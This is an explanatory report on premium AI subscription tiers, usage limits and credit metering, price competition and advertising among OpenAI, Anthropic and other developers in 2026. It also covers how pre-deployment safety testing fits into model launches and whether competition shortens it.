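# Premium AI Subscriptions, Competition Between Developers, and the Time Left for Safety Testing

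## The products, the companies and the steps to a launch

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell access to them as chatbots, coding tools and, increasingly, agents, which are programs that work through long tasks with little supervision. Individual plans range from free to $500 a month. The companies also compete through launches. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new top models eight days apart. Before a launch, each company tests its model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and critics of the industry worry that competition shortens the time for those tests.

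### What the developers sell

In this field, a developer is a company that trains models and sells access to them. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability when it is released, and models lose that status quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*, which announced a $200 plan in December 2024, described o1 as the company's smartest model, but OpenAI has long since replaced o1. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's top model for about two months before GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it.

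Developers sell these models by subscription and through an API (application programming interface). Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, and the tier they pick determines which models they may use and how much. A usage limit caps that use over a set period, such as five hours or a week. The API lets a business's own software send text to the model and get an answer. API customers pay for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a unit of text, such as a short word, part of a longer one, or a punctuation mark.

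OpenAI charges API customers $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. A business that sends in a 10,000-token report and gets back a 1,000-token summary pays 8 cents for the input and 4 cents for the output. A subscriber on the $20 plan pays nothing extra for the same summary, and after about 167 such requests in a month has used $20 worth of service at API prices. OpenAI presumably earns a margin on the API, so it would start to lose money on that subscriber at a somewhat higher level of use.

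Once a firm has written a spreadsheet program, an extra user costs it almost nothing. A language model, however, has to compute every answer afresh, on specialised chips that somebody must buy or rent and then power. The computing capacity used to run a trained model for customers is called inference compute, as distinct from the compute used to train it. Requests vary enormously in how much they need, because recent models can write out long stretches of working before they answer, and generating those tokens takes compute too. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, asked OpenAI's two newest models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle at several levels of effort. The cheapest drawing, from the smaller model, cost 2.41 cents. The most expensive, from Astra at maximum effort, cost 88.71 cents, about 37 times as much.

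A successful launch brings in customers but also takes up the chips needed to serve them. When OpenAI introduced its $200 plan, one reason it gave was that more advanced capabilities take "significantly more compute". Capacity was already a problem in February 2023, when BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT pay subscription for $20 a month* described a service that traffic frequently overloaded and a company looking for ways to cover the high cost of running it. Capacity could still run short more than three years later. Keverenge's *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped taking new customers for the plan on 10 September 2026, after what the company described as unprecedented demand for GPT-6 Astra, and did not reopen it for nearly three weeks.

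Free users also consume inference compute, and there are many of them. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In June, *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (Bisaha, 2026) reported that only 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use. The two figures cover different populations and shouldn't be divided by each other, but they suggest how much room developers see for selling subscriptions to existing users.

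### The companies and their flagship models

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its current flagship on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as a frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient one for everyday work. Both run in ChatGPT Work, a version of the chatbot that takes on whole projects, and in Codex, a coding tool.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had launched its own flagship on 9 November under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is available to any user. Mythos is for organisations, mainly in security and biomedical research, that apply for access and pass a check. Willison reports that Fable 5.2 scored slightly higher than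 GPT-6.2 Astra on various benchmarks. The two models have identical API prices, and each developer had cut its price by 20% from its previous model. This looks like close price competition, but it is not evidence that either company moved a launch date or shortened a test because of the other.

Google's current models belong to the Gemini 4 family. Willison compared one version, Gemini 4 Carbon, with the new OpenAI models on an animation task and thought it did part of the task better. According to eWeek's *AI Pricing Cheat Sheet* (2026), Google also has an advantage over the other two companies because it can bundle Gemini with online storage and build it into Gmail and Google Docs. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also competes near the top. In early September, Willison quoted a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that ranked Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 above the then-new GPT-6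 Astra. xAI sells the Grok models.

These companies also face cheaper rivals. The Chinese developer DeepSeek offers its chat app for free and has no subscription. In June 2026, eWeek found that the API list price of its top model, V4 Pro, was $1.74 per million input tokens, before a steep discount. The French developer Mistral charged $14.99 a month for its main plan, about $5 less than the usual American price, and lets business customers run some of its models on their own machines. Customers who do not need the best model can use these cheaper rivals instead, which is one reason for an expensive developer to keep its best model visibly ahead.

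### Prices since 2023

The standard price has hardly moved in almost four years, while the top price has risen 25-fold. On 1 February 2023 OpenAI set the standard price at $20 a month, which gave subscribers access at busy times, faster responses and priority for new features (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Plus*, 2023). On 5 December 2024 it added a plan at ten times that price (Metz, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*, 2024). Rivals followed within six months. Anthropic launched its Max plan at $100 or $200 in April 2025 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Offers $200 Monthly Chatbot Subscription*, 2025), and Google launched a $250 plan in May (Axios, *Google is putting more AI in more places*, 2025). OpenAI also added a cheaper plan at $8, which it started in India in August 2025. In January 2026 it extended the plan to every market and announced plans for advertising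 on its two cheapest tiers (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*, 2026). By June 2026 both OpenAI and Google had split their top tier into versions at about $100 and $200. In August OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*, 2026). The $500 plan arrived on 29 September 2026. At the same time, OpenAI was halving the usage included in its $200 plan (Constantin, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, 2026).

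### From a trained model to a customer

A new model passes through roughly six steps before customers can use it. The steps overlap, and developers do not all take them in the same order.

Training comes first. The developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then adjusts it in post-training so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. The developer's management decides what to train and how much compute to use. During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are versions of the model from particular points in the process. A developer's documentation sometimes lets readers estimate roughly how much time was available for the remaining steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, and the model was on sale by 10 September. OpenAI could not have finished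 the model before the last of its training data existed, so the rest of training and any testing of the finished version must have taken place within a little over four months.

After training, or even before it ends, the developer's own staff start using the model. Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release to complete software migrations that the company says would otherwise have been infeasible. The developer decides when internal use begins and who gets access. Some of the risk begins at this stage, because a model with access to real systems can do damage inside the company before customers know the model exists.

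Pre-deployment testing, the step at the centre of the dispute over speed, covers a model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour and the strength of its safeguards. The developer's own teams run much of it. External evaluators also take part, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside help: evaluators who run their own tests, reviewers who check OpenAI's methods, and subject experts who try the model on realistic problems from their field. OpenAI offers to pay all of them and says that payment never depends on the result. However, because the developer grants access, it controls which version outsiders see and when.

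A test result can be applied with confidence only to the version tested. OpenAI's outside evaluators have worked on early checkpoints since GPT-4, and a model can change afterwards. GPT-6.2 was apparently still changing close to its launch. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that when early reviewers complained that the model got stuck in loops and declared tasks finished too soon, OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements. Those reviewers were judging the product's quality, and such late changes need not affect its safety.

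The developer uses test results to help choose safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering out dangerous requests and checking who the customer is. It usually does this under its safety framework, a written policy on which results call for which protections. Safeguards can also block legitimate work, and a customer whose work is blocked may well try a competitor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and acknowledged that they might get in the way of some legitimate security research, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported.

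At or near launch, the developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and test results, and decides what goes in it. OpenAI includes summaries of outside evaluations and has let several evaluators, including METR, publish fuller reports. But its contracts require evaluators to get approval before publishing and to keep an unreleased model's outputs confidential. OpenAI says it reviews the reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under these terms, an evaluator who thought a test was too short could not freely publish the findings before the launch.

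Release is the last step, and it can be general or staged. In a general release, any customer, paying or free, can use the model. Under staged access, as with Mythos, the developer gives the model first to selected or vetted users, and to everyone else later or never. GPT-6.2 Astra became available on launch day to API customers and to subscribers on several paid plans, from the $20 plan up. Some developers also use releases to learn about their models. OpenAI released the first ChatGPT as a "research preview" to find its strengths and weaknesses through use. Releasing models in steps and correcting the problems that users run into is called iterative deployment.

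It is hard to establish who gives the final approval for a launch. OpenAI writes that outside assessments help inform its deployment decisions, but its account of external testing does not name the person or committee that makes them. In practice the decision belongs to the developer, which stands to gain from an early launch. Governments can also intervene. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models had earlier been withdrawn under government directives.

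### Three separate questions

The charge that competition makes AI less safe by rushing its release bundles together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

In principle, one can tell whether testing before launch has become shorter by comparing when evaluators received a model, which checkpoint it was, and when customers got it. Calendar time is an imperfect measure of testing, since a team with better tools or more staff can do in a week what once took a month.

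If testing has become shorter, competition is only one possible cause. Developers might also spend less time on each model because they have automated their tests, or because they now release small upgrades every few weeks instead of a large one every year. Competition can affect prices, advertising or who gets a model first without changing the testing schedule. A launch soon after a rival's may be a response to it, but when every developer launches often, the timing may also be a coincidence. Internal messages or testimony from people involved in the launch decisions would be stronger evidence.

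It is hard to tell whether shortened testing has caused harm, because a hurried test may happen to miss nothing and even a thorough one may miss a fault that appears only once millions of people use the model. To blame an incident on shortened testing, one would have to show that the problem existed before release and that testers would probably have found it with more time.

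## What subscriptions cost and how usage limits work

OpenAI sells five paid plans to individuals, from $8 to $500 a month, and Anthropic sells three, from $20 to $200. Neither developer publishes how much use each plan includes, and both changed their limits in autumn 2026.

### Plans and prices

OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three Pro plans, Pro 100, Pro 200 and Pro 500, each named after its monthly price. Two cheaper plans, Go and Plus, cost $8 and $20 a month, according to a price guide by the software company Lindy. In ordinary chats, Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model, while Plus and Pro users get GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Plus subscribers can use Astra, the most capable model, in Work and Codex. Individuals need a Pro plan to use it in chat, where OpenAI calls it GPT-6 Pro, according to OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6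 Astra in Work and Codex*.

Anthropic's paid plans are Pro, Max and Ultra. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic renamed its Max 20x plan Ultra, kept the price at $200 a month and removed the five-hour usage limit for verified accounts, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）*, a dated log of price changes. CostBench's *All Claude Plans & Pricing* lists Ultra at $2,400 a year, which is the same price, and Pro at $20 a month.

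In June 2026 Google cut its entry plan, AI Plus, from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, a month after lowering its top plan from $250 to $200 (PYMNTS, *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers*, 2026). Meta, whose AI had always been free, began testing paid plans in May. xAI offers free and paid versions of Grok. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) compared the free versions of five assistants, including Grok, and found that none is a time-limited trial.

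| Plan | Monthly price | Models | Usage limits or recent change | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna in chat | Unlimited text chat, limited access to the rest | Oct 2026 |
| OpenAI Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna in chat | Up to 3 hours of voice a day, on a smaller voice model | Oct 2026 |
| OpenAI Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol in chat; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in Work and Codex | Five-hour and weekly limits | Nov 2026 |
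| OpenAI Pro 100 | $100 | As Plus, with GPT-6 Pro in chat | Work and Codex allowance doubled on 29 October | Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI Pro 200 | $200 | As Pro 100 | More than Pro 100; September's cut cancelled | Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI Pro 500 | $500 | As Pro 200, with a much faster Astra | The highest allowance; doubled on 29 October | Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic Free | $0 | Sonnet, Haiku | "Limited" | Nov 2026 |
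| Anthropic Pro | $20 | Adds Opus; Fable only for an extra charge | The base amount (1x) in both windows | Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic Max | $100 | Adds Fable, for up to half the weekly limit | 5x in both windows | Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic Ultra | $200 | As Max | 10x a week; no five-hour limit for verified accounts | Nov 2026 |
| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | Gemini | Price cut from $7.99 | June 2026 |
| Google top tier | About $100 or $200 | Gemini | Dearer version cut from $250 | June 2026 |
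| xAI free tier | $0 | Mostly the smaller Grok model | Small amounts of the stronger model | Sept 2026 |
| Meta paid plans | $7.99 to $19.99 | Meta AI | In testing | May 2026 |

Anthropic's plans offer no bulk discount on weekly usage. Max costs five times as much as Pro and includes five times the usage, while Ultra costs ten times as much as Pro and includes ten times the usage. The two more expensive plans also include access to Fable, Anthropic's best model, within the allowance, and give subscribers priority when traffic is high.

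Prices at the low end fell in the summer of 2026. Google cut the price of AI Plus by 38%, and OpenAI was considering reductions in June. The pressure also reached the API, where Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% increase in the price of Claude Sonnet 5 three weeks before it was due on 1 September. By late November, though, Google was raising prices for business customers. According to oaoage's log, it was doubling the API price of two Gemini 4 models on 1 December, from $2 to $4 per million input tokens and from $10 to $20 per million output tokens. The term "price war" therefore describes the cheap consumer plans better than the market as a whole.

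### From a monthly fee to a meter

A subscriber's fixed monthly fee buys a limited amount of use. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (2026), by Megalaa, Kan and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes this allowance as a number of hidden credits. Each request uses some of them.

The number of credits a request uses depends on the model and the type of token. Output tokens use the most credits, and fresh input uses fewer. Cached input, which is text the model has already processed earlier in the same conversation, uses very few because the developer has stored the results of that work. OpenAI does not tell Plus and Pro subscribers how many credits their plans contain, but it publishes the rates for business customers. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it charges them 200 credits per million tokens of fresh input, 10 per million tokens of cached input, and 1,000 per million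 tokens of output.

For example, a coding request in which Astra reads 10,000 new tokens, rereads 100,000 cached ones and writes 2,000 uses 5 credits, with 2 for the new input, 1 for the cached input and 2 for the output. The same request would use 1.25 credits with GPT-6.2 Sol and 0.075 with GPT-6 Luna. Without a cache, the Astra request would use 24 credits. Someone who switches to a smaller model, or who stays in one conversation instead of loading the same files into a new one, can therefore get several times as much out of the same plan. Astra's API price of $8 per million input tokens implies a rough exchange rate of 4 cents per credit, so the 5-credit request is worth about 20 cents.

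OpenAI deducts 2.5 times the usual amount from a subscriber's usage allowance for Fast mode and 8 times for Ultrafast, its quickest setting. A Pro 500 subscriber who used Ultrafast for everything would get through an eighth as much work as one who always used the standard speed.

Subscribers see their usage only as a percentage of a limit, not the calculation behind it. There are usually two limits, one for a five-hour window and one for a week, and work stops when either is reached. FinOps LLM's *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (2026) explains that the weekly window in Codex starts with a subscriber's first request after the previous window ends, so two people on the same plan can have different reset days.

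The weekly limit caps how much a customer can cost the developer, and the five-hour limit keeps the customer from incurring that cost all at once. A developer needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so a thousand customers who each use a week's allowance on Monday morning require far more chips than a thousand who spread it out. OpenAI removed the five-hour limit from Work and Codex after releasing GPT-5.6, then restored it on 25 August 2026 for Plus subscribers but not Pro subscribers. *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that the limit would help it manage computing resources and keep the weekly allowance generous.

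A customer who reaches a usage limit can wait for it to reset, move to a more expensive plan or, for some features, buy credits to pay for extra use on top of the flat fee.

### How the limits change

A developer can make a plan less generous by shrinking the allowance, adding a window or charging more credits for each token. An alert customer will notice a smaller advertised allowance or a new window. A change in credit rates only makes the meter fill faster, which also happens when a task is harder. Megalaa and colleagues point out that developers can change these rates at any time without announcing it.

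OpenAI disclosed one such change in late November 2026, after the fact. During the launch week of GPT-6.2, it had mistakenly deducted too little from most users' allowances. Once it corrected the error, subscribers reached their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol than the week before, according to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026). An allowance that had lasted ten hours would now last a little over seven on Astra (29% less) and eight on Sol (20% less). OpenAI did not bill anyone for the difference and gave subscribers one free reset. Some subscribers suspected that the company was short of computing capacity, and they could not have told from the usage meter alone whether OpenAI had corrected a mistake or deliberately cut their allowances.

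The $200 plan has changed the most. OpenAI first sold it with a promise of unlimited access to its smartest model. By spring 2026 there were two Pro versions, which OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed with 5 or 20 times the limits of Plus. The $200 version returned on 30 September, after the pause in sign-ups, with about half its previous allowance in API dollars, Keverenge reported. OpenAI argued that cheaper models and the removal of the five-hour cap would make up for the cut. Existing subscribers could keep the old allowance until 29 October. OpenAI also removed the multiples from its pricing page.

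The cut never reached those existing subscribers. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, reported that OpenAI cancelled it on 29 October after a month of complaints and announced that it was doubling limits on all three Pro plans. For Pro 200, OpenAI doubled only the reduced allowance that new subscribers had been getting, and longer-standing customers kept what they already had. If the multiples from the spring still held, Pro 100 now includes half as much usage as Pro 200, up from a quarter, which is in proportion to the plans' prices.

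OpenAI made a larger change in December. Until then, ordinary ChatGPT conversations had their own limits, and a programmer who had used up the Codex allowance could still talk a problem through in chat. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* announced a single allowance for both, measured in tokens. Replies from the Instant setting do not count towards it. *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how large the combined allowance would be. On 1 December, TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* described a Reddit post by a Plus subscriber who had used a quarter of the allowance for a five-hour window in seven minutes, a pace that would exhaust it in under half an hour. One post is weak evidence about the typical customer. It also came within days of the GPT-6.2 correction, so either change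 or both may have affected the subscriber's usage.

### Measuring what a plan is worth

Since the meter is visible and API prices are public, an outsider can estimate what a plan's full usage allowance would cost through the API. Megalaa and colleagues send a model repeated prompts designed to use many tokens of one type and very few of any other, then record how far the meter moves. Suppose two million output tokens move a weekly meter by 4 percentage points. The weekly limit would then be 50 million output tokens, which would cost $2,000 at an API price of $40 per million. They repeat the test for each plan, model and type of token, and recommend doing so daily because the rates can change at any time.

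SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic's subscriptions offered more than five times the value of OpenAI's. It also argues that no plan has a single dollar value, because credit rates inside a subscription can differ greatly from the ratios between API prices. The same $200 therefore buys more or less depending on the model and the work. The comparison dates from 5 October, after OpenAI cut the $200 plan and before it reversed the cut, so the gap is probably smaller now. SemiAnalysis also sells this data through a dashboard of subscription limits, which is available only to customers of its financial model of the industry, and the article advertises both products. The firm therefore has a reason to stress how opaque and changeable the limits are, though OpenAI's record that autumn supports the point.

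FinOps LLM, which sells audits of AI spending, analysed logs of real work in Codex. It divided the API cost of the requests by the percentage points of the weekly allowance they had used, then multiplied by 100 to estimate the value of a full week. Across 27 weekly windows, a full week on the $20 Plus plan had been worth a median of $67 since August 2026. That is about $290 a month, or more than 14 times the price. For the $200 plan, it projected $1,340 a week by assuming that 20 times the Plus limits applied to the weekly window as well as the five-hour one. That assumption may not hold, since the Anthropic plan formerly called Max 20x has a weekly allowance of 10 times the base amount.

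Estimates of how much computing a single plan provides can vary widely. PYMNTS quoted the cost-management company Finout, which found that power users of Anthropic's $200 plan could consume $600 to $1,500 of computing at API prices. The same month, SemiAnalysis put the figure for a $200 Claude plan at up to $8,000. Both estimates are well above the subscription price. Some of the difference between them must come from the choice of model and workload, and some from the gap between what a busy programmer uses and the most the limits allow.

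### Who pays for the heavy users

A $200 plan that can consume $8,000 of tokens at API prices has a ratio of 40, so a subscriber who uses 2.5% of the maximum has received $200 of service at those prices. If the service cost the developer half the API price, the ratio would be 20, and the developer would lose money on any subscriber who used more than 5% of the maximum. Caswell (2026), in *'The math doesn't work'*, took the June estimate to mean that heavy users were getting an enormous discount.

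The plan can still pay for itself if few people use it that heavily. Suppose most subscribers use $50 worth a month and a few use the full $8,000. At API prices, the light users' fees cover the heavy users' consumption only if no more than about one subscriber in 53 is a heavy user. Gym memberships work the same way, and in both cases light users accept the arrangement because they like a predictable bill and don't know in advance how much they will need. Unused allowance disappears at the reset.

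The extreme users appear to be rare, judging by one of OpenAI's figures. On its business plans, where customers can pay for what they use, Codex costs an average of about $100 to $200 per developer per month. That is roughly the price of a Pro plan, and someone consuming $8,000 a month would be using 40 to 80 times as much. The comparison is imperfect because people are more careful when they pay for each task, and flat-rate plans attract the people who expect to use them most.

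SemiAnalysis's rough numbers for Anthropic suggest that light subscribers' fees do not cover the full cost of subscriptions. Subscriptions bring in 10% of the company's revenue but can take over 40% of its inference compute. At exactly 40%, each percentage point of compute earns 0.25 points of revenue from subscribers (10/40) and 1.5 points elsewhere (90/60), so a unit of compute earns one sixth as much from subscribers. If subscriptions took half the compute, it would earn one ninth as much.

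Whether that is a loss depends on what else the chips could be doing. If API customers are waiting for capacity, each hour of chip time spent on a subscriber earns a sixth of what it could have. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, as some presumably do at night, a subscriber's request costs little more than electricity. Five-hour limits and the pause in sign-ups after GPT-6 Astra make more sense as ways to manage busy hours than as ways to raise the average price.

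Megalaa and colleagues think the subsidy can make sense as marketing. They credit OpenAI's free resets with part of a surge in the use of Codex, and say the goodwill several times forced Anthropic to abandon planned cuts to its own subscriptions. Someone who learns a tool on a subsidised plan may later get an employer to buy it at full price. Developers may also get training data from subscribers, since Anthropic lists model training as something individual customers must opt out of, while its team and enterprise plans exclude it by default. Developers have been adding to the subsidy. Anthropic lists new monthly API credits of $100 with Max and $200 with Ultra, matching the price of each plan.

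Heavy users are expensive to serve, which also gives developers a reason to release more efficient models. When OpenAI reversed the cut to Pro 200, it also promised better models and efficiency gains that would make allowances go further. GPT-6.2 Astra uses 20% fewer credits per token than GPT-6 Astra, and 60% fewer for cached input. If the lower rates reflect lower costs, a developer short of chips has a reason to release each new model quickly, regardless of what its rivals are doing.

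### Why there are so many versions

Economists call this practice price discrimination by version. The seller cannot tell how much each customer would pay, so it offers several versions and lets customers choose. Suppose 90 people would pay up to $20 a month for a chatbot and ten professionals would pay up to $200. A single price of $20 would bring in $2,000 a month from all 100 customers, and a single price of $200 would bring in the same amount from the professionals alone. If the developer could sell a basic version to the 90 at $20 and a full version to the professionals at $200, it would take in $3,800.

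Professionals may, however, settle for the basic version. If it is worth $150 to them, buying it at $20 leaves them $130 better off, so the developer can charge at most $70 for the full version before they switch. Revenue is then $2,500. If the basic version is worth only $30 to them, the full version can cost up to $190 and revenue rises to $3,700. The developer therefore gains by keeping the basic version weak in the ways that matter to professionals, even where improving it would cost nothing.

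Improving a cheaper AI plan usually costs the developer money, so it is hard to tell how much of a restriction is strategy and how much is cost. OpenAI's limits on its main voice model clearly reflect cost, because every hour uses computing power. Plus subscribers get up to three hours a day, Pro 100 subscribers get up to 15, and Pro 200 subscribers have no limit. Other restrictions are harder to explain by cost. When OpenAI introduced Ultrafast for Astra, Pro 200 subscribers could not unlock it even by buying credits, although credits would have covered the higher rate. Anthropic could let Pro subscribers use Fable under their ordinary allowance and deduct more for it, but it makes them pay separately. Both companies may be short of capacity for their most demanding services, which would justify these rules, but a seller might also set the same rules to give professionals a reason to move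 up a tier.

Versioning works only if customers cannot resell what they buy. A subscriber whose allowance is worth many times its price could resell spare usage to businesses below API rates and still profit. OpenAI prohibits account sharing and reselling access. But in September it began a limited preview that widens the subsidy by letting subscribers spend their allowance in outside apps that OpenAI has approved.

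### Free and advertising-funded tiers

Developers use the same methods to keep the cost of free tiers down. Vonk found that free users mostly get the small, fast model, with limited access to the stronger one. Their conversations can also hold less text. ChatGPT accepts about 12 pages of text as input on the free plan, 40 on paid plans and 250 on the most expensive tier. Free users also get less access to extras such as file uploads and memory. Of the five free versions, Claude's offered the most of these extras and ChatGPT's the least.

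A small model makes unlimited free chat affordable. At OpenAI's business rates, GPT-6 Luna uses one eightieth as many credits as GPT-6.2 Astra for fresh input and for output. A message with 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output would use 0.00625 credits, worth about a fortieth of a cent at 4 cents a credit. Sending 20 such messages a day would use about 15 cents of service a month. Someone still has to pay for this, since a billion people chatting at that rate would use $150 million of service a month. Long conversations cost more because the model has to process all the earlier messages too.

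OpenAI presented the adverts it planned for its Free and Go tiers as a way to keep both affordable, and promised that Plus and every plan above it would have none. Avoiding adverts thus became another reason to pay for a higher plan, while Go customers would pay a fee and still see them. Advertising also changes which users a developer wants. Subscribers who use the service more cost more to serve but pay the same fee. Heavier use by free users also raises costs, but it gives the developer more chances to show adverts, so it is profitable as long as an advert earns more than the small model costs to run.

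PYMNTS took Meta's test of paid plans as a sign that even a company built on advertising sees limits to what adverts can fund. Meta has considered charging $199.99 a month for its agent, Hatch, about the same as the $200 plans from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bisaha reported that only 3% of US households pay for AI, which would be about four million homes. That figure excludes people whose employers pay, and professionals are the most likely buyers of the expensive plans. Bisaha found in June that sign-ups were still growing, while PYMNTS wrote a week later that subscriber growth had slowed, and both may well be true. Text chat is now free and unlimited, so developers have to persuade the remaining households with something the free tier lacks, most obviously a better model.

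## How subscriptions are advertised

Developers advertise their paid plans mainly on the quality of the newest model and on how much of it a subscriber can use. A rival's launch can undercut either claim within weeks. Anthropic also promotes itself on safety, which has helped it win business customers, but a competitor and several critics have called its warnings about dangerous models a form of marketing.

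### Selling the newest model

A developer usually launches a model with a table of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The table compares the new model with its predecessor and its rivals. The developer compiles the table and can therefore leave out tests on which its model does badly.

The lead on these tests can change quickly. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) describes an example from late 2025. Claude had led almost all the public coding benchmarks until OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex narrowly beat it on some and Google's Gemini 3 beat it on others. In late November Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and returned to the top of most leaderboards. Anthropic needed a new model, rather than more advertising, to restore its claim to the best coding model.

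Customers may respond to such changes, though the evidence is mixed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes a slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to users disliking several Opus releases and being impressed by GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI released Astra only in September, so it cannot explain slower growth in July and August. Mowshowitz also mentions a possible seasonal lull and customers' objections to Anthropic's data-retention rules.

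Developers also charge for early or exclusive access. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, subscribers on the $20 plan could use it that day, while free users stayed on a smaller model. Early access is worth more when launches are frequent. If free users get each new model a month after subscribers do, subscribers are ahead for one month a year when launches are annual, and for six months a year when there is a launch every two months.

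Promises of more usage are vaguer. Until autumn 2026, OpenAI advertised its $100 plan as "5x more usage than Plus" and its $200 plan as "20x more usage". As Megalaa and colleagues point out, developers state these multiples only relative to their own plans, so a customer cannot use them to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. A more efficient model makes allowances go further, so a launch can also give a developer a better usage offer to advertise.

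A free limit reset, such as the one OpenAI gave in late November 2026 after its metering correction, returns every subscriber's usage meter to zero before the window ends. This one-off gift costs less than a permanent increase in the allowance. It is worth most to the heaviest users. Someone who has used 90% of a weekly allowance gets nearly an extra week's worth, compared with very little for someone who has used 10%. Heavy users are also the most likely to exhaust their allowance while trying out a new model, so a reset soon after a launch keeps them from going to a rival to finish their work.

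Low early prices can attract customers too, but raising them later is difficult. In June 2025, Anysphere angered many users of its coding tool, Cursor, by raising prices, and partly blamed Anthropic, whose models Cursor relied on. Around the same time, Anthropic gave its own subscribers fewer requests for the same fee, which Kahn calls "a stealth price hike". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, acknowledged that the company had communicated its price changes badly and said everyone in the industry was still working out what to charge.

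Neither company had advertised its old terms as temporary. Anthropic did give notice of the price increase it planned for Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026, but then cancelled it. Customers are unlikely to accept a higher price for an old model once rivals have released better or cheaper ones, so a developer that wants to charge more has a reason to introduce the higher price with a new model.

### The Super Bowl campaign

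On 4 February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of adverts and released four commercials mocking the idea of advertising in chatbots. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s hilarious Super Bowl spot skewers potential AI ads* (2026), the company pledged that customers would never see sponsored links near their conversations and advertisers would never influence Claude's answers. It planned to show two of the commercials during the Super Bowl four days later.

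Each commercial shows two people talking, one of whom plays a chatbot. According to heise online's *Anthropic jabs at OpenAI with Super Bowl ad*, short pauses and perfectly formed answers reveal which one is the chatbot before it begins a sales pitch. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam Altman’s skin* reported the tagline as "Ads are coming to AI, but not to Claude". Anthropic did not name OpenAI, but OpenAI had announced its plans for adverts only weeks before.

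OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered the same day with a post of more than 400 words. He found the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", and wrote that OpenAI's most important principle for adverts ruled out what they showed, according to TechRadar's *I wonder why Anthropic would go for something so clearly dishonest* (2026). He also accused Anthropic of being "authoritarian" and of selling "an expensive product to rich people". OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, added: "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) reported both responses.

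OpenAI's published rules support part of Altman's complaint. According to Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*, OpenAI had said that it would label adverts, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and leave them out of chats about health or politics. It had also kept Plus and the more expensive plans free of adverts, so a customer choosing between the two companies' $20 plans would have seen no adverts on either. The contrast in the campaign applied only to people on ChatGPT's two cheapest tiers. Altman's jibe about price was also selective, because both companies had a free plan and charged the same for their standard plans, although only OpenAI sold a cheaper paid plan.

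Unlike benchmark tables and early access, a promise to carry no adverts still holds after a rival releases a better model. The campaign therefore gave Anthropic a selling point that did not depend on its next launch, though the company was still competing on models. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, saw the exchange as a sign of increasingly open rivalry, with both companies racing to dominate the market for agents.

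### What consumer authorities have required

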